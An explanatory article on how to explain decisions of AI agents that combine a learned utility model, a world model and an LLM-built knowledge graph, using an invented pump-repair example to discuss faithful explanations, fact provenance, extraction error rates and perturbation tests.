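# Explaining the Decisions of AI Agents That Combine Learned Utility, a World Model and a Knowledge Graph

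## The parts of the agent and what it means to explain its decisions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, observes the results and uses them to adapt its behavior. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define agents in much this way in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, and the definition covers anything from a chess program to a chatbot that books flights. Some agents combine components that do separate jobs. One possible design has a utility model, which learns from rewards how to score outcomes; a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to; and a knowledge graph, which stores facts extracted from written sources by a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text.

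Explaining an agent's decision means telling somebody why the agent made it. Research on explanation began with simpler programs that take one input and return one output. The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan et al., 2026) argues that methods from that period struggle with agents that plan, remember and act over many steps. Combining three parts adds another difficulty, because an odd action may result from a false fact in the knowledge graph, a bad prediction by the world model or a skewed score from the learned utility, and somebody who sees only the action cannot tell which.

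### Reward, policy and utility

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. The result is often a policy, a rule that maps the agent's current state to an action and is usually a neural network. Some methods train the policy directly. Others estimate how valuable each state or action is and derive the behaviour from those estimates (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Causal-aware Large Language Models*).

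An action that earns nothing now may pay off much later. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, give the case of a text adventure in which picking up a lamp scores no points, although the player will need it to get through a place without light. Training therefore aims at expected future reward, which is the average, over everything that might happen, of this sum:

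r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The term r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that uses a γ of 0.997. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 74 per cent of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5 per cent.

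A utility model is any function, learned by reinforcement learning, that scores outcomes or actions, whether the score stands for immediate reward or expected future reward. DreamerV3 has both kinds of score. A reward predictor rates each state the agent imagines, and because the agent imagines only 16 steps ahead, a second network, the critic, estimates the reward after that. The two scores need different explanations. A person can at least ask what about a given moment earned its predicted reward, but the critic's output combines an entire future, including the agent's own later behaviour, into a single number.

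### The world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world models from other predictors by three properties: their predictions depend on the action, the agent uses those predictions to make decisions, and the model can run on its own output. Running the model on its own output produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states for a sequence of actions. Small errors accumulate during a rollout, so a long one can drift far from anything the real environment would do.

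Many world models are harder to explain because they predict compressed vectors of numbers, known as latent states, instead of pictures or sentences. MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in Go and chess, never turns its predictions back into observations, so a person has no picture of the predicted board to inspect. A second complication is that reinforcement learning researchers, including Hafner and colleagues, often count the reward predictor as part of the world model. For explanation, it is better to keep prediction and scoring apart, because "the pump will probably fail" and "a failure would be very bad" are different claims, and either can be wrong on its own.

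*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) uses "world model" more loosely, for any record an LLM agent keeps of its task, tools and surroundings, so a list of notes could qualify. Rollouts require a world model in the narrower sense, one that predicts next states.

### The knowledge graph

*Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) defines a knowledge graph as a structured representation of knowledge. The graph stores entities as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. Peng and colleagues' game-playing agent holds triples such as (tree, in, forest) and (egg, is, interactable).

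People can read, correct or delete a triple, but a graph may hold thousands of true, readable facts that had no bearing on a given action. An explanation therefore has to show how a fact reached the decision, and this differs between designs. In agents built around an LLM, according to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), memory acts mainly through the prompt, the text that the LLM receives before it answers. Facts can also feed the world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes world models that consist of an LLM with fixed weights, whose predictions depend on documents or examples placed in its context. Facts that arrive this way affect what the agent does by changing what it expects to happen.

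### How the parts produce a decision

Put together, the parts give a simple decision rule. The agent scores each action open to it as

score(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, K) × U(s′)

and takes the action with the highest score. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The letter s stands for the current state, a for the action and K for the facts that the agent has retrieved from its graph. P is the probability that the world model assigns to each next state, and U is the utility model's score for that state. To look several steps ahead, the agent replaces single next states with rollouts, adds up the predicted rewards along each one and puts the critic's estimate at the end. The rule is a simplification in one respect: it lets facts act only through prediction. A fact such as "the spare part is out of stock" might well belong in the scoring too.

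In an invented example of the rule, a maintenance agent looks after one factory pump and must choose whether to repair it now or wait until the next inspection. Its utility model scores outcomes as negative costs, in arbitrary units, with separate amounts for lost production, parts and safety.

| Outcome | Production | Parts | Safety | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair now | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
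| Wait, and the pump fails | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Wait, and the pump holds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An LLM has read the manufacturer's manual and added a triple to the graph: (seal, has heat limit, 80 °C). The pump is running at 85 °C. Without the triple, the world model puts the chance of failure before the next inspection at 0.05. With it, the predicted chance is 0.30. The scores for waiting are then:

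- without the triple: 0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × 0 = −1
- with the triple: 0.30 × (−20) + 0.70 × 0 = −6

Repairing scores −4 either way, so the agent repairs the pump if it holds the triple and waits if it does not. The choice changes at a failure chance of 0.20, where waiting also scores −4. If the triple had raised the chance only to 0.15, it would have changed the prediction but not the action, and listing it as the reason for the decision would have been a mistake.

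### Planning at decision time and running a trained policy

The pump agent plans at decision time, meaning it compares predicted futures when it chooses an action. Many agents with a world model do not. DreamerV3, for example, uses its world model for training. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that in the Dreamer family, real experience updates the world model, which then generates the rollouts used to train the policy and the value estimates. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, Hafner and colleagues sample its actions directly from the policy network "without lookahead planning". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this approach background planning and contrasts it with PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, which planned as it acted.

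This distinction determines what there is to explain. When the pump agent plans, it computes the figures −6 and −4 and chooses the repair by comparing them. An engineer can log both figures. If a trained policy network instead took in the sensor readings and the triple and output "repair", the agent would never compute a −6. The engineer could still use the world model afterwards to predict what waiting would have led to. The prediction might be sensible, but an explanation based on it would be a reconstruction. It would match the real cause of the decision only to the extent that the policy had learned the same thing during training, which someone would have to check. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses DreamerV3, so it has to deal with this possible mismatch.

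Some designs combine the approaches. TD-MPC, which Zidan and colleagues describe, learns values by reinforcement learning and also optimises over predicted trajectories when it acts. The pump agent chooses in the same way, but it also uses facts from a knowledge graph.

### Which systems have which parts

Most published agents have two of the three parts. HEX-RL, Peng and colleagues' text-adventure agent, learns from reward and keeps a knowledge graph of triples, but its published architecture has no separate model of how the game will respond to an action. DreamerV3 has a utility model and a world model but no knowledge graph.

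AriGraph is a more confusing case because its creators call it a world model. In *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024), an agent explores a text game and updates a knowledge graph with triples that an LLM extracts from what the agent reads. The graph records the current state of the game, but no component predicts the next state from an action, so AriGraph has no world model in the narrower sense. It also has no learned utility. The game returns rewards, but the experimenters hide them from the agent and use them only to grade it. An LLM chooses the action after reading the retrieved facts and a plan written by an LLM.

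More recent work comes closer to the full combination. Chen and colleagues use an LLM to extract causal links, such as the link from tree to wood, in Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. An LLM then uses the graph to set a goal, and a policy trained on reward pursues it. The graph shapes both the goal and the policy, but the method has no rollouts to predict what either would lead to. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses LLM planners, which draw on a graph of subgoals and a store of facts about entities to guide a reinforcement-learning agent. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) adds lookahead, with predictions that depend on facts extracted from earlier episodes. But one LLM serves as both world model and value function, and its weights don't change, so the scores come from its general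 training rather than from reward.

The nearest match is *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a working system that links fact, prediction and action as in the pump example. An LLM goes through the agent's past attempts and builds a knowledge graph of requirements, such as how many units of B it takes to make item A. Together with action rules and a map of the surroundings, the graph becomes program code that corrects the predictions of an LLM acting as world model. The world model predicts only whether an action will succeed or fail. Before acting, the agent proposes a step, gets back the corrected prediction and a suggestion, and revises its plan until it is predicted to succeed. In one illustration, the agent fails with a stone pickaxe, the extracted knowledge corrects the world model's prediction, and the agent switches to an iron pickaxe.

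WALL-E 2.0 beat earlier methods by 16.1 to 51.6 per cent in success rate on Mars, a Minecraft-like test environment. This is decent evidence that extracted knowledge can usefully steer a world model, although the figures don't separate the contributions of the graph, the rules and the map. The system, which its creators call "RL-free", has no learned utility model and relies on an LLM's judgement instead.

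| System | Learns from reward | Predicts the results of actions | Extracted facts | How it picks an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEX-RL, by Peng and colleagues | Yes | None described | Graph of triples | Trained policy |
| DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None | Trained policy |
| AriGraph, by Anokhin and colleagues | No | None described | Graph of triples | LLM reads retrieved facts |
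| Causal-aware LLMs, by Chen and colleagues | Yes | None described | Graph of causal links | Trained policy with a goal from an LLM |
| *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* | No | Yes | Set of single facts | Planning at decision time |
| WALL-E 2.0, by Zhou and colleagues | No | Yes, as success or failure | Graph of requirements | Planning at decision time |

A short search found no system from 2025 or 2026 with all three parts, though one may exist. Nothing in the designs above suggests that the parts are hard to combine, since TD-MPC's learned values and WALL-E 2.0's graph-corrected predictions would fit the same decision rule. But without a known example, the evidence on explaining these agents comes from systems with fewer parts, and whether a method carries over to the full combination must usually be inferred.

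### What counts as an explanation, and for whom

Suppose the factory's technician asks why the agent ordered a repair and is told that the pump is old. The pump may well be old, and old pumps do fail, so the technician accepts the answer. But age played no part in the calculation, and the agent would have waited if the triple about the seal had been missing. The answer is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is not faithful, because a faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision. Raza and colleagues similarly ask whether an explanation reflects the system's real computation or is an appealing story told afterwards. An explanation can be both faithful and plausible. The danger is that listeners can judge only plausibility for themselves, because checking faithfulness requires access to the agent.

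The technician was probably asking why the agent repaired the pump *rather than waiting*. An answer to this kind of question is a contrastive explanation. It can leave out everything the two options have in common and report only the difference. Here, waiting scored −6 because of the seal, and repairing scored −4. This works only if the agent considered the alternative. If the technician asks why it did not order a new pump, the answer is that replacement was never among its options, and running more rollouts will not produce a better explanation.

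Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post-hoc explanation is computed after the decision, for an agent that was not designed to give one. Other agents have explanation built in. Peng and colleagues, for example, designed HEX-RL to identify the triples that weighed most in its choice. A post-hoc method can be a good experiment, although the term is sometimes used dismissively, as if it meant "made up", and Raza and colleagues warn that such methods can give unstable results. One post-hoc method is the perturbation test, in which an engineer changes or removes one input or part, runs the agent again and measures how the decision changes. If deleting the triple makes the pump agent switch from repairing to waiting, that is strong evidence that the triple mattered.

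How much of this a person needs depends on their job. Raza and colleagues sort the audiences for explanations by what each needs to do with them. They based their list on published work and ran no user study, so it is more a reasoned guess about people's needs than a measurement, but it still fits the pump.

In their account, a user needs a plain explanation that leads to some action, and a way to object. For the technician, that means one or two sentences: the seal is running above its heat limit, which makes a failure before the next inspection likely enough to justify the repair. The technician can act on this, for example by looking at the seal, or dispute it if last month's crew fitted a seal with a higher limit.

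A developer needs to find faults, and a one-sentence explanation is not enough for that. If the repair was a mistake, the LLM may have extracted a wrong fact from the manual, the world model may have given too much weight to a correct heat limit, or the utility model may have set the penalty for failure too high. All three errors would lead to the same unnecessary repair, but each needs a different fix. So the developer needs to see the intermediate values (the retrieved triple, the 0.30, the scores of both actions) and be able to change one while holding the rest fixed.

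An auditor comes from outside after the decision, perhaps because of an accident, and has to establish what happened without relying on the operator's word. For auditors, Raza and colleagues list reproducible traces and evidence that ties outcomes to decisions. For the pump agent, the auditor would want to rerun the decision with the graph and the models as they were that day. The auditor would also want the triple's provenance, which is the record of its source and processing steps, to check which edition of the manual the LLM read and whether the page gave 80 °C.

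In their table of priorities, Raza and colleagues put faithfulness near the top for developers and auditors, and usefulness and fairness at the top for users. This is believable as a ranking of what people ask for, but it seems risky as a guide to design, because the technician is the person most likely to notice that the fact is wrong. If the real limit is 180 °C and the LLM dropped a digit, a faithful explanation sends the technician to the seal, where they can discover the mistake. The unfaithful explanation about the pump's age gives them no reason to check the seal, so the false triple stays in the graph and leads the agent to order the next repair.

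## Where the facts in the knowledge graph come from

When the technician disputes the heat limit behind the repair order, the question becomes why the agent believes the limit is 80 °C. This question can have a definite answer for a fact in the graph, because an LLM wrote the triple on a particular occasion, from a particular text. Later steps may have renamed the triple, merged it with another or deleted it. If the system recorded all these steps, someone can go back through them and find the one that went wrong.

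### How an agent builds its graph

An LLM reads a passage and writes triples. The system then decides which names refer to the same thing, compares the new triples with the old ones and removes any that are out of date. AriGraph, the memory for text games described above, doesn't merge names but does the rest. Anokhin and colleagues published its prompts, so readers can follow a fact through the system in some detail.

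After each action, the game returns a short description of what the player can see, and an LLM turns the description into triples. Under its prompt, the LLM must limit each triple to seven words and split complicated ones, so "John, position, engineer in Google" becomes (John, position, engineer) and (John, work at, Google). It must also preserve uncertainty, so a description of John as a possible winner should become (John, could be, winner).

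These triples make up the semantic part of the memory, which holds the agent's general knowledge of its surroundings. The episodic part stores the full text of every observation as a separate node. An episodic edge connects that node to all the triples the LLM extracted from it. To trace a triple's source, an engineer can follow its episodic edge back to the observation and read the original text.

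Before adding new triples, the system collects the existing ones about the same objects and uses an LLM to identify which are outdated. If the player picks up a broom, (broom, is in, inventory) replaces both (kitchen, contains, broom) and (broom, is on, floor). The system prompts the LLM to keep an old triple when in doubt. It deletes the replaced triples from the semantic part but only ever adds to the episodic part.

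AriGraph doesn't merge names, so "grill" and "grilling" can end up as two unconnected nodes. The agent partly compensates by searching by meaning instead of spelling, so a search for "grill" can still find (bbq, used for, grilling). Other systems merge names explicitly. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025) describes some that group equivalent names into clusters and others that have an LLM choose from a list of candidates.

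The agent also uses the episodic edges itself, to retrieve old observations that might help with the current step. It first finds relevant triples and then scores each past observation as

relevance = (n / N) × log₂ N

where N is the number of triples that came from the observation and n is how many of them the search found. An observation with four of its eight triples found scores 1.5. An observation that produced only one triple always scores 0, on the reasoning that its text is unlikely to add anything to the triple. That makes sense for the agent, but a person checking the triple wants exactly that text. The observations that the agent retrieved are therefore a poor guide to where its facts came from, and a checker should follow the edges directly.

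Anokhin and colleagues reported how fast the graph grew but not how accurate it was. They considered a comparison with a true graph too difficult, because the same facts can take many forms. The game results give some indirect evidence of accuracy. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent that saw only its current room but had AriGraph scored 593 points on average. A comparable agent without the graph scored 342, and one that saw the whole explored level scored 675. Each agent had three runs and the scores varied widely, but the averages suggest that the graph kept much of the information that mattered. They are weak evidence that any single triple is true, since an agent can do well with plenty of false facts that never come up.

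### Errors in the graph and how common they are

The most obvious error is a fact that the LLM made up. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which presents an LLM system for open-ended research, checked all 6,014 triples from the first round of 100 tasks. Of these, 0.65 per cent had no basis in the source, 1.48 per cent were related to the source but not directly stated in it, and 0.27 per cent distorted its meaning, for example by reversing cause and effect. The total of 2.4 per cent is low, but it amounts to about 144 doubtful triples, which have the same form as the others.

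Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, also found few invented facts. The current version of their study tests seven LLMs on 17 research articles about children's mental well-being. GPT-5.4 scored 4.83 out of 5 for accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.59, and Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model, scored 3.98. Another LLM gave these scores and agreed exactly with human experts on 81 per cent of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. They also warn that LLMs may oversimplify conditional relationships, which is probably a greater danger for the pump than invented facts.

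Suppose the manual gives the seal a heat limit of 80 °C for water and 120 °C for oil. The triple (seal, has heat limit, 80 °C) uses a figure from the manual, but the LLM has dropped the qualifier "for water", so the triple is wrong for a pump that moves oil. AriGraph's prompt makes such losses more likely because it instructs the LLM to keep triples short and split long ones. For example, if John is an engineer at Google and a director somewhere else, separate triples for his positions and employers don't show which job is where. *Wikontic* (2025) addresses this with a prompt that lets the LLM attach qualifiers, such as a date or a place, to a triple.

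A lost "not" is worse, because it turns a fact into its opposite. *KGCQual* (Misra, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which leading extraction tools mishandled negation in up to 40 per cent of cases. That figure is a worst case and shouldn't be read as the rate for current LLMs. The paper's own metric compares extracted triples with an ideal graph derived from the sentence's grammar, and a score of 0 is a perfect match. On one of its three test sets, the best of three LLMs scored 0.28, the rule-based tool ClausIE 0.22 and triples written by people 0.16. The older tool's lead over the LLMs is surprising, but even the human triples scored well above 0, so the metric seems to penalise harmless rewording as well as real mistakes.

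One merging error is a false merge, which gives one thing the properties of another, as when the pump has two seals and the graph treats them as one. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports hand checks of two types of merge, with 100 merges checked for each. Two were wrong among merges of entries with the same name, and 9 were wrong among merges where the names differed and the system treated one as an alias of the other. The facts in that study came from an LLM's memory rather than from documents, so the rates may differ for a graph built from manuals.

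A missed merge leaves the same thing in the graph twice, with its facts divided between the copies. In *CORE-KG* (2025), which builds graphs of human smuggling networks, adding a step that works out which expressions refer to the same entity cut duplicates from about 30 per cent of nodes to about 20 per cent. A missed merge is awkward for an explanation because it produces no visible false statement. The agent fails to find something it has already read.

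Finding outdated facts is the step with the weakest results. *EMERGE* (Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues, 2025) paired passages from Wikipedia with the changes they imply for Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Given a passage and the triples that the passage made obsolete, GPT-5.1 correctly marked only 37.6 per cent of them. With triples retrieved by a search instead, the figure fell to 12.5 per cent. AriGraph's task is easier, because a text game states directly that the broom is now in the inventory, whereas Wikipedia passages often only imply that something has changed. A factory's maintenance notes would probably fall somewhere in between.

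EMERGE scores only how many of the right changes a model finds, so it does not penalise a model for also deleting good facts. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) counts both missed and wrong updates in memory systems that learn about a user from long conversations. Mem0-Graph, which stores memories in a graph, made 24.5 per cent of the required updates correctly, missed 75.2 per cent and got 0.3 per cent wrong. The researchers point out that very few facts reached the updating stage, often because the system had never stored the older version, so the 0.3 per cent figure is weak evidence that its updates are reliable. A later system, *MemReader* (2026), made 94.6 per cent of updates correctly on the same benchmark. How often LLM memory keeps stale facts therefore depends on the system, and an engineer has to measure the rate for the one in use.

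### From a document link to a record of the computation

Provenance lets a person check a fact for these errors, and its simplest form is a link to the source document. Chen, Jiang and colleagues store the source file and section with each triple extracted from an article. Their system also derives new triples by splitting compound terms and adding broader concepts, but it records the source of these only as "split" or "abstract". To trace a derived triple back to the article, a person must first find the original triple.

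*The EpisTwin* (Servedio, Aghilar et al., 2026) links facts about a user to the calendar entry, note or photo they came from. For a photo, an LLM writes a caption and the system extracts triples from it. If a triple is false, the photo alone won't show whether the error came from the caption or the extraction, so a good record would keep the caption too. AriGraph's episodic edges also link facts to their sources, and they work well because a game observation is only a few sentences long. With a link to a 300-page manual, the technician would have to read much more to check a fact.

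A more precise record points to the exact span of text. TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, list three uses for it: checking the triple against its evidence, estimating how much confidence the evidence deserves, and letting people audit disputed facts. Because an LLM can misquote, a program should check that the quoted words appear in the source. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) describes a check that accepts a quotation if it is at least 70, 75 or 80 per cent similar to the source, depending on the threshold used. This tolerance is useful for documents with scanning errors, but it would let through a wrong temperature, the mistake that matters most for the pump. A sentence with "80 °C" and the same sentence with "180 °C" differ by only one character, so either would easily pass as a quotation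 of the other. The check ought to require an exact match for numbers.

Even an exact span covers only a single fact, and an answer may depend on several. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, present a system that also records how an answer was computed from the facts, which database researchers call how-provenance. It works as follows:

1. An LLM extracts triples from a text and quotes the words that support the subject, the relation and the object.
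2. A program without any LLM looks for each quotation in the text and stores its exact position. If it can't find one, it asks the LLM for a correction.
3. The system gives every extracted triple an identifier. If two passages yield the same triple, it keeps both copies, each with its own source.
4. An LLM translates the user's question into SPARQL, a query language for graphs.
5. A database runs the query and returns the answer with a formula that shows which triples it used and how it combined them.

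In the formula, multiplication means that the query needed both triples, and addition means that either route was enough. To extend the invented pump example, suppose the agent looks up the heat limit that applies to its pump. Triple a is (pump, has part, seal). Triple b is (seal, has heat limit, 80 °C), taken from the manual, and c is the same fact taken from a service bulletin. The formula for the answer "80 °C" is

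a·b + a·c

Replacing a triple with 0 shows what happens without it. Removing b leaves the term a·c, so the agent would still find the limit through the bulletin, but removing a leaves no terms. A plain list of the three sources would not show this difference, which the technician who discovers a misprint in the manual needs to know about because correcting b alone would leave the agent with the same belief.

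El Amrani and Galárraga tested the system on 400 questions from two benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Stage reached | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| The query ran | 200 | 198 |
| The query returned an answer | 193 | 134 |
| Complete trace from answer to text | 193 | 118 |

That makes 311 complete traces, or 78 per cent. The conditions were favourable, because the LLM had access to the question, the expected answer and the reasoning evidence while it built the graph and wrote the query, and the graph contained only passages that the benchmark had marked as relevant. Such traces are therefore technically possible, but a system answering new questions from a large library would presumably do worse.

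An answer can also have a complete trace and still be poorly supported. One question was which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* comes from. The system correctly answered India, and the word "Indian" appeared where the trace located it, but it described the film, not the director. Another question was when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The answer, 1986, was right and both triples behind it had good support, but the query had never established that the company published the game. Both flaws were visible only because a person could compare the query with the source text.

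The trace doesn't help when the query finds nothing. For a question about the birth date of a man's father, the graph contained both the father and the date, but under two identifiers for the same person, which is the missed merge again. Without an answer, there was no formula to inspect, so El Amrani and Galárraga found the cause by looking through the graph and the query themselves.

GraphRAGProv can give such an exact account because its answer is the result of the database query. In AriGraph, an LLM reads the retrieved facts and chooses an action, and no formula describes what happens inside the LLM. For the pump agent, how-provenance would explain how the graph returned 80 °C, but not how the world model uses that number to predict a failure.

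### A complete record for the pump triple

For the invented pump agent, a full provenance record might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Error that it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | No. 4127: (seal, has heat limit, 80 °C) | |
| Document | Manufacturer's manual, third edition, with a stored copy | The LLM read an old edition |
| Span | Page 42, characters 310 to 349 | The LLM invented the fact |
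| Quotation | "Shaft seal: do not exceed 80 °C (water)." | The LLM changed a digit or dropped a "not" |
| Qualifier | Pumped liquid is water | The fact doesn't apply to this pump |
| Extraction | 3 February, with the LLM version and the prompt | A faulty prompt affected other triples too |
| Merging | "Shaft seal" merged into "seal" | The pump has a second seal with another limit |
| Status | Current; replaces no earlier triple | The fact is out of date |

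Nobody can reliably reconstruct the entry on extraction later. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues note that an LLM's output can vary with the prompt and with the settings that control how it picks words. A second reading of page 42 might therefore produce a different triple, which would not explain the first one.

With this record, the technician can open the manual, compare the sentence with the triple and decide whether the agent was right to believe it. If the manual is wrong, the record shows whom to ask. But the record doesn't show whether the belief affected the repair. The system wrote nearly all of the record on 3 February, when the LLM read the manual, and that part would be the same if the agent had never looked at the triple again.

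If the agent retrieved the triple before its decision, that is better evidence that the triple affected the decision, but it is still not enough. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues found that a capable LLM can answer correctly from its own memory when the search misses the necessary facts. An LLM that learned about pump seals in training might likewise predict a failure at 85 °C with or without the manual. A perturbation test is needed to find out whether the triple affected the decision.

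### Why deleted facts must be kept

Suppose that in March the crew fits a new seal with a limit of 120 °C, and the agent replaces the old triple. In June an auditor asks about the February repair. The graph now contains only the new limit, and 85 °C is well below it. If the auditor reruns the decision with this graph and the predicted chance of failure falls back to 0.05, the agent chooses to wait. The February repair then looks like a mistake, although it was reasonable given the old limit.

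AriGraph would partly have this problem. It keeps the old observation, so the auditor could still read the text that gave the agent its belief. But Anokhin and colleagues describe no log of deleted triples, and without one the auditor would have to work out which triples the LLM extracted at the time and when it dropped them. EMERGE handles this better by marking expired facts as deprecated instead of removing them. The agent can ignore a deprecated triple when it plans, and the auditor can still find it. False merges should also be marked as deprecated, because an engineer who separates two seals in the graph will otherwise erase the record of why the agent made every decision that confused them.

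The record also needs two sets of dates, one for when the fact was true of the pump and one for when it was in the agent's knowledge graph. If the crew changed the seal on 1 March but the graph wasn't updated until 10 March, a repair the agent ordered on 5 March depended on a fact that was already false. The first set of dates alone would suggest that the agent had the new limit and didn't use it.

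A serious argument against keeping every fact is that a person may have a legal right to have their data removed. Servedio and colleagues regard permanent deletion as an advantage of knowledge graphs because of this right, and because it is far easier to delete a node than to remove data from a neural network. The right could matter even for facts about a pump seal, since maintenance notes may name the worker who fitted it. One compromise would be to erase the content of a personal fact but keep an entry stating that the agent held a fact there between two dates. The auditor then couldn't fully explain a decision that relied on the erased fact, but would know that the remaining facts were not the whole basis for it.

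## Testing whether a fact in the graph influenced the decision

An agent can retrieve a fact and still make the same decision it would have made without it, because its LLM may have already learned the fact in training. The fact's provenance looks the same whether or not the fact influenced the decision, so an engineer has to change the graph and run the agent again to find out.

### When the LLM already knows the answer

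*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking an LLM which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. The LLM can remember that the answer is the euro, or it can follow a graph from Paris to France to the euro. The answer is the same either way, so it doesn't show which the LLM did. The paper's benchmark, also called GRACE, therefore keeps each question fixed and changes the graph. It has 4,028 questions, each with five versions of a graph taken from Wikidata.

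| Version of the graph | Change | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Euro |
| Broken | A link that the answer depends on is missing | Insufficient information |
| Similar alternatives | Extra entities of the same type, such as the franc as a former currency | Euro |
| Hubs | Extra entities with many connections, such as Europe | Euro |
| Swapped | The French franc takes the place of the euro | French franc |

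The swapped version tests most directly where an answer comes from, because an LLM that follows the graph will choose the franc. In a run where the system always consulted the graph, the LLM chose correctly for 60.90 per cent of the intact graphs and 42.38 per cent of the swapped ones. The questions were the same and the graphs had the same form, so most of this gap probably comes from the LLM's memory.

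The broken graphs test whether the LLM can detect that a necessary fact is missing. Given all the remaining facts, it correctly chose "insufficient information" in 55.41 per cent of cases. Pham and colleagues then added scores for each fact's relevance to the question. The scores raised accuracy on every version that still supported an answer, but lowered it to 47.39 per cent on broken graphs. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is still relevant after the cut, and marking it as relevant seems to make the LLM more likely to supply the missing step itself. Adding a component that estimates whether the graph as a whole supports an answer raised accuracy on broken graphs to 67.85 per cent. These figures may be too high, because about 99 per cent of the broken graphs contained the words "Unknown entity", which could have revealed the cut.

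A relevance score is therefore poor evidence that the agent used a fact, and a citation is not much better. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied LLMs that answer from text passages and cite them. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. An LLM that repeated the false value had used the passages, while one that gave the original value had used its memory. Across six LLMs, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims tested came from memory. The four larger models gave a citation for 89 to 100 per cent of these claims, about as often as for claims that came from the passages.

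All six LLMs were small by current standards, with at most about 15 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. The tendency to cite unused sources would still matter for the pump agent, because if its LLM predicts a failure and cites page 42 of the manual, the technician learns only that the manual agrees with the prediction, not that the prediction depended on the manual.

### Removing one part of the graph at a time

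Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, apply the perturbation test to LLMs that answer questions from a knowledge graph. Their method works as follows:

1. The system retrieves the part of the graph that relates to the question and merges nodes that mean the same thing, such as "Gold Watch" and "The Watch".
2. An LLM answers the question from this part of the graph. This is the baseline answer, a₀.
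3. The system removes one node with all its edges, or one edge, and the LLM answers again. This gives the answer aₚ, where p is the missing part.
4. The system turns both answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measures how similar they are.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for every node or every edge.

The importance of a part is then

importance(p) = 1 − similarity(a₀, aₚ)

If the answer stays the same, the part scores 0. Finally, the system divides every score by the highest one, so the most important part always scores 1. This last step can make irrelevant facts look decisive. If the LLM answered from memory and no removal made much difference, raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 would become 1 and 0.5. An engineer should check the raw scores first.

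One of their examples asks what material Della's gift to Jim is made of in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi". The answer given is "Gold watch". Removing the node "Della" changed the answer most, followed by removing "Gold Watch". The answer is wrong, because in the story Jim already owns the gold watch and Della buys him a platinum chain for it. The test measures what produced an answer, not whether the answer is true, so a developer can use it to look for the cause of an error.

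Li, Bladinieres and colleagues compared XGRAG with RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes words or sentences from retrieved text. They used the F1 score, which is high when a method finds most of the important parts and flags few unimportant ones.

| Method | What it removes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGRAG | Nodes | 0.62 |
| XGRAG | Edges | 0.52 |
| RAG-Ex | Words | 0.54 |
| RAG-Ex | Sentences | 0.34 |

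The difference between 0.62 and 0.54 is the reported 14.81 per cent improvement. The result for edges is more relevant to the pump agent, because a triple is an edge, and on edges XGRAG scored slightly lower than RAG-Ex did with single words. The tests used five LLMs with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On the one story with reported results for all five, F1 ranged from 0.44 to 0.71, so the choice of LLM affected the score more than the choice of method.

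A more serious problem is that XGRAG's evaluation counted a part of the graph as truly important if its text was similar enough to the answer, because there was no independent record of what influenced each answer. Text can resemble the answer without having influenced it. Suppose the pump agent answers "repair the pump". The triple (pump, had last repair in, March) resembles this answer and would probably count as important even if the agent ignored it. The triple (seal, has heat limit, 80 °C) shares almost no words with the answer, although removing it changes the decision. A perturbation test that correctly identified the heat limit would therefore score lower. The improvement in F1 shows that XGRAG is better than RAG-Ex at finding facts that resemble the answer. A fairer benchmark would use graphs where the cause is known, for example because the facts concern invented entities that no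 LLM could have read about in training.

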